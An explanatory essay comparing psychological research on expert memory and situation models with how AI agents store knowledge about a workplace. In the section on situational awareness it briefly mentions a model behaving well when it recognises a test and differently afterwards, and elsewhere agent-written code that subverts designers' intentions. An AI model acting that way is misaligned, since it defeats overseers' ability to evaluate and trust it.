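# What expertise research predicts about AI agents gaining deep situational knowledge

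## The question, and how people and AI agents hold knowledge

People who work in one place for years learn things about it that even able newcomers don't know. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such knowledge forms. Their findings bear on whether an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, can come to know a workplace the way a long-serving employee does.

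Suppose a large billing program starts sending some customers the same invoice twice. A capable programmer who joined last week reads the error logs, finds the function that sends invoices, and spends a day adding a check that blocks the second copy. A colleague who has maintained the program for ten years hears about the duplicates and immediately thinks of the mail server. Six years ago, an older server used to lose messages, so someone wrote a small job that resends any invoice without a delivery receipt after ten minutes. On Tuesday the infrastructure team switched to a new server that is slow to send receipts, so the job is resending invoices that have already arrived. The maintainer calls the person who made the change, and the duplicates stop by lunch. She also knows the unwritten rule against touching the invoicing code in the last week of a quarter.

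The newcomer may well be the better programmer. The newcomer could also have found nearly every fact the maintainer used, either in the code's change history or by asking the right person. But nothing in a report of duplicate invoices mentions mail servers, so the newcomer had no reason to look into them. The maintainer already knew the facts, and reading the report was enough to remind her of the relevant one.

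*Deep situational knowledge* is knowledge of one setting (its history, people, systems and unwritten rules) good enough to act well there without looking most things up. It differs from general skill. The maintainer could use her programming skills at another employer, but most of what she knows about receipts and quarter-ends would be useless there.

### The vocabulary of human memory

Psychologists classify memory partly by how long it lasts. *Short-term memory* holds a few items for seconds, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. *Working memory* includes both this brief storage and the mental work people do on what is stored. For example, the maintainer keeps both the ten-minute limit and the slow receipts in mind, and sees that together they produce duplicates. *Long-term memory* keeps things for minutes to a lifetime, and its capacity is so large that the usual difficulty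 is retrieving the right item. Experts seem to escape some of the limits of working memory in their own field. One explanation is *long-term working memory*, the theory that they learn to use long-term memory for the temporary storage a task needs.

Knowledge can also be divided by content. *Episodic* knowledge is memory of particular events, such as the night the old server lost four hundred invoices. *Semantic* knowledge consists of facts that a person can state without recalling where they learned them, such as the resend job's ten-minute wait. *Procedural* knowledge is knowing how to do something, and people often find it hard to put into words. For example, an experienced maintainer skimming a log can spot an odd line without being able to say what makes it odd.

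These kinds overlap. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) notes that cognitive scientists often treat them as distinct systems, but that research on *consolidation*, the reworking of stored experience into a more organised or more lasting form, suggests that they interact and gradually change over time. After enough nights of mail server trouble, the maintainer no longer needs to recall any one of them. She believes that mail is a likely cause of a new problem, and checks it first out of habit.

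### Where an agent can keep knowledge

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop controlled by other software, called a *scaffold*. The scaffold assembles a text from the task and the latest results, and the model continues it. The scaffold then looks in the continuation for an action, such as opening a file or running a test, carries it out, and adds the result to the text before the loop repeats.

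The model itself keeps nothing between these steps, so the software has to supply any earlier information again with each call. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a framework for describing how agents work, calls language models "stateless" for this reason. Knowledge of the billing program therefore has to be in one of four places.

**Weights** are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. Knowledge in the weights can be used without a search, so it is the closest match to what the maintainer carries in her head. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and agents, describes the drawbacks. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they hold nothing about later events. They encode probabilities rather than the exact records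 a database would hold, and a model can produce false statements where it has little evidence. Changing the weights takes a lot of computation and can damage the model's existing abilities. To put knowledge of the billing program in the weights, a company would use *fine-tuning*, which is further training that changes the weights, here to teach the model about a particular setting.

The **context window** is the text that the model can take into account at once: the instructions, the files the agent has opened, and the reasoning it has written so far. It serves a role similar to working memory but is vastly larger. Liang and colleagues put the windows of leading models in 2025 on the scale of millions of tokens, but add that long inputs take a lot of computation to process and that models tend to make less use of the middle.

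**External memory** consists of files, notes, databases and transcripts stored outside the model. *Retrieval* finds passages there and places them in the context window. The contents have no effect on what the agent does until they are retrieved. For example, a note about the resend job helps with a case of duplicate invoices only if something in the case leads the search to that note.

**Software and tools.** The scaffold, its standing instructions and the tools it offers can also hold knowledge of a setting. If someone added a script that compares receipt times whenever an invoice goes out twice, the agent would follow the maintainer's hunch without any record of where it came from. Agents can also write such procedures themselves. Sumers and colleagues consider this much riskier than adding facts to a store, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

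The four places differ in what is left of them once a session ends.

| Place | What it might hold about the billing program | What changes it | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The program's code and documents, if the company fine-tuned the model on them | Training | Remain, but contain nothing from the session unless someone trains the model on it |
| Context window | Today's log and the notice about the new server | Every step of the task | Gone, unless the software saved a copy |
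| External memory | A note that the new server is slow to send receipts | The agent or a person writes, edits or deletes entries | Remains, for later sessions to retrieve |
| Software and tools | A script that compares receipt times | The agent or a person edits the code | Remain, and work whenever a later session uses them |

By default, an agent that traces the duplicates to the mail server on Wednesday starts Thursday with the same weights and an empty context window. The maintainer can remember Wednesday's lesson without deciding to, but the agent will have it only if some part of the system saves it in lasting storage.

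Researchers disagree about which kind of human memory corresponds to each place an agent holds knowledge. Sumers and colleagues take their categories from Soar, an older computer model of human problem-solving, and count the weights as procedural memory. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) counts them as semantic memory, compares databases of past material to episodic memory, and uses "procedural" only for *skills*, stored procedures that an agent can load and follow. The weights hold both facts and know-how, so each label describes only part of what they hold.

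The split between short-term and long-term memory fares little better. As Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, point out, one and the same store can play either part, depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it. They describe agent memory through three operations instead. With the notation for multiple agents left out, their scheme is:

Mₜ₊₁ = E(F(Mₜ, φₜ))

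mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

Here Mₜ is everything in memory at step t, and φₜ is what that step produces, such as tool output or reasoning. Formation, F, selects what may be useful later. Evolution, E, fits it into the existing memory by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts or discarding what has little value. Retrieval, R, takes the current observation oₜ and the task Q and returns the relevant content mₜ. The policy π, which is the model running inside its scaffold, then chooses the action aₜ.

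In the invoice case, the scheme separates three failures that look identical from outside. The agent may never have recorded the change of server (a failure of F). It may have recorded the change but left in place an older note that gives the old server's receipt times (E). Or the notes may all be correct, but a search for "duplicate invoice" may not turn up a note about mail (R). In each case the agent blocks the second copy, as the newcomer did. People also have to select, integrate and recall information, so it makes more sense to compare them with agents operation by operation than to look for a part of the agent that corresponds to the hippocampus.

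*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use. This excludes a growing file of notes that never changes what the agent does, and a trick that the agent works out but loses when the session ends. An agent also learns poorly if it loses an old ability with each new lesson. The definition doesn't specify where the change takes place, so it is wider than *continual fine-tuning*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as repeated fine-tuning in which each round starts from the previous version of the model. Much current work doesn't change the model's weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely frames the problem as one of managing context, which in practice means choosing what text to give the model.

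### Situation awareness and situational awareness

Two established terms sound much like deep situational knowledge, and even more like each other.

The term *situation awareness* comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment and complex systems. Mica Endsley's standard definition, from 1995, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A pilot who sees the altitude falling, understands that an engine has lost power, and foresees that the aircraft will not clear the ridge has all three. This awareness is of the world around the operator, and it goes out of date within minutes or seconds.

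In AI research, *situational awareness* concerns what a model knows about itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for it. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, it must be able to recognise which of these stages it is in now, and its knowledge must be *self-locating*, meaning that the model connects it to itself. For example, a film star with amnesia reads in a newspaper that the star needs a daily medicine. He has learned a fact about himself, but he won't look for the medicine until he realises that he may be the star. Situational awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

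Writers do not use the two terms consistently. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, uses the AI researchers' spelling for Endsley's concept. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply Endsley's definition to AI systems but limit it to information about the outside world, so by their account self-driving cars have high situational awareness and no self-awareness. Under Berglund and colleagues' definition, such a car has no situational awareness either, because it knows nothing about how engineers developed it. *AI Awareness* also discusses, under the heading of self-awareness, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether models know such things as their own name and number of parameters. It is clearer to use *situation awareness* for an operator's grasp of what is happening, and *situational awareness* for a model's knowledge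 of itself and its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge.

Deep situational knowledge differs from both of these. It takes years to build and it lasts, and the maintainer uses it to understand what is happening at a given moment. An agent could know the billing program thoroughly without knowing whether its current task is a test. The two kinds of knowledge can overlap, though, because a workplace that uses agents is likely to have documents about them.

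### The inference under test

If expert performance depends on certain properties of memory, agents that lack those properties should fall short in predictable ways, unless they can achieve the same result differently. An agent that can't should do well when the task description contains or points to the facts it needs, and badly when success depends on something nobody thought to mention. It should also perform about as well in its fiftieth week on the billing program as in its first.

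The weak point in this argument is the "unless", because some properties of expert memory may exist only because people read slowly and can hold little in mind at once. An agent that can reread years of change history whenever a fault occurs has less need to remember it. In chess, psychologists traced the strength of masters to patterns they had stored over years of play, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching around 200 million positions a second. Rereading recovers only what somebody recorded, though, and the rule about quarter-ends isn't in any file. So for each property of expert memory, we need to ask whether the work itself requires it or whether it makes up for a human weakness. An agent's lack of that property predicts failure only if the work requires it.

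The evidence about people comes from laboratory experiments on memory and comprehension, and from field studies of experts at work. The evidence about AI agents comes from experiments on each way of holding knowledge, from forecasts and measurements of how much familiarity helps, and from tests such as *Continual Learning Bench*. The tasks in that benchmark share a structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that an agent can discover only if it carries something over from one task to the next.

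## Laboratory studies of how experts store and recover information

The laboratory work began in the 1940s, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players. He found that the masters thought of better moves but didn't look further ahead or consider more moves. He also found that masters could rebuild nearly all of a position on an empty board after seeing it for a few seconds, which weaker players couldn't do.

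### Chess positions and chunking

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on a second board. From middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Some of these positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, which bothered the master. On nine calmer positions, the scores rose to 81, 49 and 33 per cent of the pieces. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

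So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the board as a few *chunks*, familiar patterns that memory treats as single units. Short-term memory has to hold only a label for each chunk, and the label gives access to the full pattern in long-term memory. A master with room for five labels can recall 20 pieces if each label stands for four.

They filmed the players copying a board that stayed in view to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance. The same boundary appeared in the memory test. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other defended one another, stood on neighbouring squares or shared a colour far more often than by chance. After a longer pause, the next piece usually had little to do with the last. More than three quarters of the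 master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of one colour. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, found the same two-second boundary with different equipment, although their masters used much larger chunks.

The master recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.3, as well as larger ones. This didn't fit the assumption that everyone has the same short-term memory capacity, which predicts that a master's chunks should be larger but no more numerous. Chase and Simon suggested that he might be organising his chunks into something bigger, or filling gaps from his knowledge of typical positions.

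The finding about random boards also needed correcting. Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, reports that masters have a modest advantage over weaker players on random positions seen for up to ten seconds, though they place only about 5.5 of 25 pieces. The advantage grows with more time. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reproduces this pattern with CHREST, a computer model of chess memory, and attributes it to the number of chunks that strong players have stored. Hambrick (1998) cites an estimate that a master knows as many as 100,000 configurations. With that many, a few are likely to appear on a random board by chance.

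Neil Charness found a more serious problem for Chase and Simon's theory in 1976. He gave chess players another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and their recall hardly suffered. The interruption should have erased any labels held in short-term memory, so the players had apparently already stored the position in long-term memory. But under the theory, learning a single new chunk takes about eight seconds, and the players had seen the whole board for less time than that.

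### Training a memory for digits

Nobody can tell how much of an established expert's ability was there at the start, so Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, trained an ordinary student, Steve Faloon (SF in the papers), from scratch. In a 1929 experiment, two students had increased their memory for digits to 14, but the report gave no details of how they did it. Ericsson recalled in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that this was the question he most wanted to answer. An experimenter read Faloon random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one shorter. Faloon began with the usual span of about seven digits. After two years and more than 250 hours of practice, he could repeat about 80.

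For the first four days Faloon rehearsed the sounds of the digits, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his digit span jumped. He was a competitive runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times. He coded 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a "near-world-record mile time". For digits that couldn't be times, he later added ages (896 was a very old man of 89.6) and years. Chase and Ericsson tested whether the codes mattered by giving him lists with no possible running times, which reduced his span by a fifth. Lists made up entirely of running times raised it by 27 per cent.

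The codes alone were not enough, because after a month Faloon had trouble keeping more than three or four running times in order. He got past this by combining his groups of digits into larger groups, and a few months later he got past a second plateau by adding another level. Chase and Ericsson called this hierarchy a *retrieval structure*, which is a learned, stable set of cues that an expert ties new information to and later uses to recover it. An old example is the method of loci, in which a person imagines each item in a different room of a familiar house and later recalls the items by imagining a walk through the rooms.

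A second student practised for about a hundred hours without one. She invented codes as distinctive as Faloon's, such as turning 9365342 into 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m., but she grouped the digits on the spot, whereas Faloon always decided on his groups beforehand. Her progress matched his until she reached about 18 digits, where she stayed for several weeks before giving up. Another runner, whom the experimenters taught to use Faloon's whole system, was slightly ahead of where Faloon had been after 75 hours. With one person in each condition, differences in motivation could account for part of the gap, but the method does seem teachable. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes training two people with average memories to recall strings of 80 to 90 digits, using historical dates or concrete nouns as codes and the method of loci as the retrieval structure.

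### A worked example

Suppose a learner who uses Faloon's method hears the 16 digits 3492194341315782. Before the first digit arrives he has decided to divide the list into two halves, each with two groups of four. (Faloon could keep four groups in order without the halves, but they show how the hierarchy works.)

| Place, decided in advance | Digits | Code | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, first group | 3492 | A mile in 3:49.2 | Near the record, just under 3:50 |
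| First half, second group | 1943 | A year | Near the end of the Second World War |
| Second half, first group | 4131 | A mile in 4:13.1 | Slower than the other mile |
| Second half, second group | 5782 | Two ages, 57 and 82 | 25 years apart |

While the experimenter is reading out 1943, the learner is still working on 3492. He recognises it as a mile time, notes how good it is, and links it to "first half, first group", after which he can stop thinking about it.

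To recall the list, he thinks of "first half, first group" rather than searching for digits. He can always produce this cue because he chose it before the list began. It reminds him of the near-record mile, which reminds him of 3, 4, 9 and 2. He says them and goes on to the next place, so he never has to hold more than a group or two in mind at once. He doesn't confuse the two miles because each has its own place and he noticed which was faster.

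*Skilled Memory and Expertise* (Ericsson, 1988) reports an experiment in which runners described random four-digit numbers as running times and later tried to recover the numbers from their own descriptions. Even elite runners could reliably recover only the first two digits. To recover all four, a learner also has to notice patterns within each number and relations between neighbouring numbers.

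Several results indicate that Faloon stored the digits in long-term memory. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he forgot little except the last group, which he had been rehearsing by sound. Eventually, he could recall over 90 per cent of what he had heard in an hour's session when it ended. His short-term memory had not grown. He never made a single code from more than five digits, and after three months of practice his span for consonants was about six.

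He did sometimes confuse lists. His recall got worse as a session went on, and a group from the previous list would occasionally turn up in the same place in the current one. According to the website CogSci Summaries, Chase and Ericsson's 1982 chapter concluded that the connection between the place and the digits had weakened, although the digits were still in memory and he could reach them through their running times. Reusing a cue for new contents therefore leaves the old contents in memory but makes it less certain which contents the cue will bring back.

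These results led to *skilled memory theory*, which has three principles. Experts encode new information using what they already know, they attach it to a retrieval structure, and with practice they do both fast enough for long-term memory to serve as working memory. Some of the details clearly make up for a human weakness. An AI agent with 80 digits in its context window doesn't need to arrange them in groups of four. But the second student had no reliable way to retrieve the information she had stored, and having a large memory does not solve that problem.

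### The waiter

Ericsson and Peter Polson studied a more practical skill than memorizing lists of digits. Their subject was a waiter, JC, who could take up to 20 dinner orders without writing anything down. As Ericsson describes it, they recreated his job in the laboratory, using pictures of faces as customers. Each order combined one of eight meat dishes, one of five degrees of cooking, one of five salad dressings and one of three starches.

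JC heard the orders customer by customer but stored them by category. He remembered dressings by their initials, so blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, and Thousand Island became "boot". He pictured the degrees of cooking as a line that rose and fell, and remembered the starches as patterns such as potato, rice, rice, potato. He linked the meat dishes mainly to where each customer sat. For a table of eight, he split the orders into two sets of four. When the experimenters presented the customers in random order, he was as accurate as before and needed extra time only for the table of eight.

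Ericsson and Polson then replaced the food with animals, flowers, metals and lengths of time, keeping the same number of options and a different first letter for each option. Within two or three sessions, JC did nearly as well as he had with dinner orders. His performance fell sharply when they gave him material that didn't suit his codes or categories. His skill could therefore transfer to a new subject if the material had the same structure as the dinner orders.

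### Long-term working memory

In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended these ideas into a general theory of how experts think, *long-term working memory*. As Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise Research*, explains, the theory does not add another store to the mind, but describes skills that experts acquire for using episodic memory. For JC, the process would go like this:

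1. He selects what to keep by anticipating how he will need it. He has to match each dish to a customer, so he attends to dishes and seats.
2. He connects the new information to something he already knows, often in several ways, as when four dressings become "boot".
3. He ties the result to a retrieval structure, here "dressings, customers one to four".
4. When he needs the dressings, he produces that cue again, and it brings them back. In the meantime his short-term memory is free for a customer's question about the soup.
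5. Interference is a danger, because the last table also had dressings. The cue together with the code and a sense of which table was more recent usually picks out the right set. And since the information is in long-term memory, an interruption shouldn't erase it.

The later steps depend on the first. Chase and Ericsson had already concluded that skilled memory is possible only where people can anticipate what they will need to retrieve. In the billing program example, if the maintainer learned about the resend job as "something that can send a second invoice", a report of duplicate invoices contains the cue she needs to recall it. The same report might not remind her of the job if she learned about it only as a fix for lost mail.

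Ericsson and Kintsch applied the theory not only to memory feats but also to chess, medical diagnosis and ordinary reading. They proposed that a skilled reader ties each sentence to a growing mental structure of the text, which includes a *situation model*, a representation of what the text describes. That would explain how people can follow a long story even though their short-term memory can't hold a paragraph.

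### Template theory

Simon and his colleagues instead kept the idea of chunks and asked what had to be added to it. In 1995 Howard Richman, James Staszewski and Simon published EPAM-IV, a computer simulation of DD, another runner whom Chase and Ericsson had trained on digits. The next year Fernand Gobet and Simon proposed *template theory* for chess.

Both use a *discrimination network*, a branching series of tests that sorts what a person perceives into familiar patterns. Chase and Ericsson had sketched one for Faloon. In their sketch, a group of digits that starts with 34 is a running time for a mile, three quarters of a mile or 10,000 metres. If the third digit is 9, the time is close to the mile record.

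In chess, patterns that a player meets very often grow into *templates*. A template is a large familiar pattern with slots that the player can quickly fill with the details of the present case. For example, it might fix the places of a dozen pieces in a common kind of position and leave a slot for a bishop whose square varies between games. A slot can hold a piece, a square or a whole chunk. In EPAM-IV, each test in the network takes 10 milliseconds, filling a slot takes 200 milliseconds, and learning a new chunk takes eight seconds. Because slots fill so quickly, a player could store much of a position in long-term memory during a five-second look. Templates would also provide the larger organisation that Chase and Simon suspected lay behind their master's extra chunks.

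In all the theories, experts store information in long-term memory quickly and need years of knowledge to do so, but the theories differ on how experts do it. In long-term working memory, the expert uses a practised activity to make associations that later serve as cues. In template theory, the expert recognises a pattern with blanks ready to fill. EPAM-IV is also built on the assumption that basic mental operations take the same time in experts and novices, whereas Ericsson and Kintsch hold that storing and retrieving get faster with practice. Faloon's pauses between groups shortened greatly over two years, but better knowledge of the patterns might also have caused this.

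### Where the predictions differ

Chess provides the clearest comparison. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that skilled players have a retrieval structure corresponding to the board's 64 squares, which lets them attach a piece to any square. Gobet derived predictions from this proposal and compared them with published experiments, several of them by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma.

| Experiment | Long-term working memory, as Gobet reads it | Chunks and templates | Result for masters |
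|---|---|---|---|
| Random position, 50 to 60 seconds | Nearly perfect recall, since every square has a cue | Poor recall, since few patterns match | At most about 60% of pieces by dictation, 70% by sight |
| Pieces of a real position, one at a time in scrambled order | Little harm | Harm, because the order breaks up the chunks | Worse recall than with pieces presented chunk by chunk |
| Following random moves without a board | Legal and illegal moves equally easy | Illegal moves harder, because familiar patterns soon vanish | Over 90% of the position after legal moves, about 20% after illegal ones |

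All three results favour patterns over a general-purpose grid, but there is also good evidence for the grid. Ericsson and William Oliver tested a player just below master level who could play without seeing the board. He memorised two positions in about 11 seconds each, and the experimenters then asked what stood on particular squares. He answered in just over a second when they kept to one position, but needed 2.4 seconds when they switched between the two at random, as if he had to bring the other board back to mind. Gobet counts this rapid access to single squares, along with the resistance to interruption that Charness found, as the strongest support for long-term working memory in chess. Remembering a pattern of a dozen pieces doesn't obviously let a player recall what is on one particular square, although Gobet points out that Ericsson and Kintsch don't explain how players get from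 patterns to squares either.

JC's results and the chess results also differ on the effect of a scrambled sequence, perhaps because the tasks differ. JC knew in advance which categories every order would contain, so any item had an obvious place to go, whereas a chess piece means little until the pieces around it are there.

### Interruptions, a novice and a set of symbols

Studies of interrupted reading tested the theory of long-term working memory more directly. Ericsson and Kintsch had argued that once a reader has stored an idea from a text, an interruption can't disrupt it. Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues found in 2015 and 2016 that longer, more demanding interruptions did reduce comprehension, at least in readers with a low working memory capacity. Delaney, who had replied to the first of these studies with Ericsson, answers that Charness's chess players had also shown small but reliable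 losses after long, demanding interruptions. In his view, the surprising result was always how much memory survived. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it weakens the original claim, which a single experiment could refute. The claim that memory mostly survives is much harder to test until someone specifies how much should survive, and for how long.

Another experiment separated memory for chess positions from skill at chess. Ericsson and Mary Harris trained a student who knew little more than the names of the pieces and how they move. Ericsson reports that over 43 hour-long sessions, her recall of middle-game positions rose from 18 to 67 per cent, about the level of Chase and Simon's master. Her memory for random positions did not improve. She had learned common visual patterns and named them herself, calling one "candlestick", for example, but she did not use which pieces attacked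 or defended which to remember the positions.

The student's training helped her put pieces back on a board but not play. Delaney takes this as support for the theory of long-term working memory, which holds that experts must encode information in the form their later reasoning will require, and that learning to do so takes far more than 50 hours. Gobet (2000), in *Retrieval structures and schemata*, replies that the case does not count against template theory, because the student had learned only a small part of what a master knows and relied on everyday knowledge that had taken her years to acquire. Both readings are possible, and on either, good recall of a setting is weak evidence that someone can act well in it. Likewise, an AI agent's correct answers to questions about a codebase are weak evidence that it can work well in that codebase.

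Ericsson, Delaney and colleagues tested whether Rajan, a memorist famous for memorizing digits, could transfer his skill to lists made from ten symbols, such as @ and #. His number codes were useless for these lists, so he practised converting each symbol into a digit until he could do it quickly enough. After eight sessions he could repeat 26 symbols. The result fits a theory of acquired skills, since Rajan changed one step of his method and kept the rest. It doesn't rule out slots, because symbols converted to digits could be stored in slots for digits.

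### The case against long-term working memory, and the replies

Gobet's more basic objection is that Ericsson and Kintsch leave so much unspecified that it is often hard to say what their theory predicts. They do not define "pattern" or "schema", although both terms are central to the theory, and they do not say how long it takes to store a cue or how fast cues fade. They also use "retrieval structure" for very different things. Faloon took months to build his and then used it unchanged for every list, but a reader builds a new one for each text within seconds. One case where the prediction is unclear is memory for several chess positions in a row. Masters' recall drops once there are four or five positions, and a master who practised for 150 sessions stopped improving at around eight. Gobet could not work out whether these results are consistent with the theory.

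Ericsson and Kintsch (2000) disputed the comparison in *Shortcomings of Generic Retrieval Structures*. According to Gobet, they argued that the two theories could not compete directly because theirs was about choosing moves and template theory was about remembering positions. They also said they had meant to exclude studies of experts' memory unless the expertise itself was in remembering. Gobet answered that their original paper certainly reads as if it covers memory experiments in chess and medicine, and that templates also figure in a model of how players search for moves. They objected too that EPAM-IV had not shown slots to be the only possible mechanism. He replied that it had at least shown them to be sufficient, by reproducing DD's behaviour over 850 practice sessions.

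Eighteen years later, Delaney, who is sympathetic to long-term working memory, made the same complaint. He calls the theory a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes underspecified, and says it needs versions precise enough to run as models. He notes that researchers had cited the 1995 paper more than a thousand times but had done little to update the theory. Some later findings count against it. Ericsson and Kintsch had suggested that people with a large working memory read better only because they have had more practice at reading. But tests of working memory that involve hardly any reading also predict comprehension, so practice can't be the whole explanation. Delaney thinks a successor may need both theories, with a smaller role for general working memory capacity.

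Gobet's claim about where each mechanism applies may be the most useful part of this dispute for understanding workplace knowledge. He accepts that people build general-purpose retrieval structures, but only when they deliberately set out to improve their memory, as Faloon and JC did. Chess masters mostly study chess to win, and their memory for positions is a by-product. Similarly, the maintainer of the billing program never sat down to memorise its history. If Gobet is right, she recalls the resend job because years of fixing faults have given her patterns that the new fault fits.

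## Laboratory studies of how people build a model of a situation

To explain the duplicate invoices, the maintainer of the billing program has to both remember the resend job and combine it with the news about the mail server. Psychologists have studied how people combine information like this mostly through reading and listening, because they can control exactly what a text contains and test what people understood.

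Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, had people listen to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Later, the researchers asked whether they had heard the same sentence ending in "beneath it". The listeners frequently said yes. They had not heard that sentence, but it is true of the scene, since a fish under turtles on a log is also under the log. Other listeners heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log, where a fish under the turtles is not under the log, and they rarely made the mistake.

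Because the change from "them" to "it" was identical in both cases, Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) conclude in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* that the listeners had stored the layout of the scene and used it to answer. The effect may be fragile. In a 2025 Bulgarian version, Rachev did not find the difference between the two scenes that Bransford and colleagues had reported, though a public atlas of replications classes the attempt as uninformative. Experiments using other methods also support the broader idea that people build a model of a situation.

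### Three levels of memory for a text

In 1983 Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch proposed that people remember a text at three levels. The *surface* level is the exact wording. The *textbase* is the set of ideas the text expresses. Psychologists write these ideas as *propositions*, such as LOOK-AT (NICK, NEWSPAPER), which stay the same under minor rewording. The deepest level is the *situation model*, which readers build partly from what they already know.

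Suppose a story begins with Nick deciding to go to the movies and looking at the newspaper to see what is playing. Four test sentences match it at different levels:

| Test sentence | Same wording | Same propositions | Same situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He looked at the newspaper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nick studied the newspaper | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nick wanted to see a film | No | No | Yes |
| Nick went swimming | No | No | No |

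*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analyses an experiment in which Susan Zimny used sentences like these to measure each level separately. She wrote 18 stories about routine events and asked people which test sentences they had read, either immediately or after 40 minutes, two days or four days. If people accept an original sentence more readily than a paraphrase, they must remember something of the wording. In the same way, the difference in acceptance between paraphrases and inferences measures memory for propositions, and the difference between inferences and new sentences that merely suit the story measures the situation model.

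Zimny found memory for wording only in the immediate test. Memory for propositions started strong and faded, though some remained after four days. The situation model stayed at about the same strength throughout. How quickly each kind of memory fades depends on the material. Kintsch and colleagues note that other experiments have often found lasting memory for wording, and that people do forget situations.

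### How a reader settles on an interpretation

*The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) proposed the *construction-integration model* to explain how readers build these representations. In the construction stage, simple rules turn the words into propositions and bring in whatever the reader associates with them, including much that is irrelevant or contradictory. In the integration stage, ideas that fit together strengthen one another and the rest fade. Kintsch wanted crude rules because rules that could choose the right meaning immediately would be very complex and hard to keep working as contexts change.

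When someone reads "The money disappeared when a masked gunman robbed the bank," the construction stage produces both meanings of "bank" that the reader knows. The resulting network has four ideas: the missing money, the gunman, a financial bank and a river bank. In this simplified example, every link has a strength of 1, 0 or −1. Each idea has a link of 1 to itself, and the money, the gunman and the financial bank have links of 1 to each other. The river bank has a link of 1 to the gunman, since he robbed the "bank" whichever kind it was, and a link of 0 to the money. The two meanings of "bank" exclude each other, so the link between them is −1.

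Activation starts out equal and spreads in rounds:

xₜ₊₁ = C xₜ / (sum of the entries of C xₜ)

Here xₜ lists the activation of each idea after round t, and C is the table of link strengths. To update an idea, the model multiplies every current activation by the strength of its link to that idea and adds the results. It then divides each idea's result by the total for all ideas, so that the activations sum to 1. In the first round, the river bank's own activation adds 0.25, the gunman adds 0.25, and the financial bank subtracts 0.25. This leaves 0.25, which is divided by the total of 2.5 to give 0.10.

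| Idea | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing money | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gunman | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Financial bank | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| River bank | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |

The river meaning of "bank" drops out because only the gunman supports it, and the financial meaning cancels that support. The reader keeps the remaining ideas, their strengths and the links between them.

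The same process could explain how the maintainer reaches her answer. A report of duplicate invoices might remind her of the resend job, customers who click "pay" twice, and an old bug in the printing code. The news about the mail server fits only the resend job, so that explanation gains strength and the others weaken.

Kintsch and colleagues ran the full calculation on the two opening sentences about Nick, using 38 elements spread across the three levels. Activation settled after seven rounds. One of the most active elements was the general idea of going to the movies, which organises the situation model but isn't a separate statement in the text. They then added up the activation each test sentence would receive. The original sentence scored 347, the paraphrase 300, "Nick wanted to see a film" 256 and "Nick went swimming" 153. On this account, people think they recognise a sentence they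 never read because it fits their situation model so well.

The calculation matched Zimny's data closely, but Kintsch and colleagues set the link strengths by trial and error, and they concede that the good fit might owe as much to such decisions as to the theory. The fit did depend on how far the links reached. Links between propositions had to be limited to immediate neighbours, while links in the situation model had to reach elements up to three steps away. When the researchers gave all three levels the same long reach, the calculation no longer matched the data.

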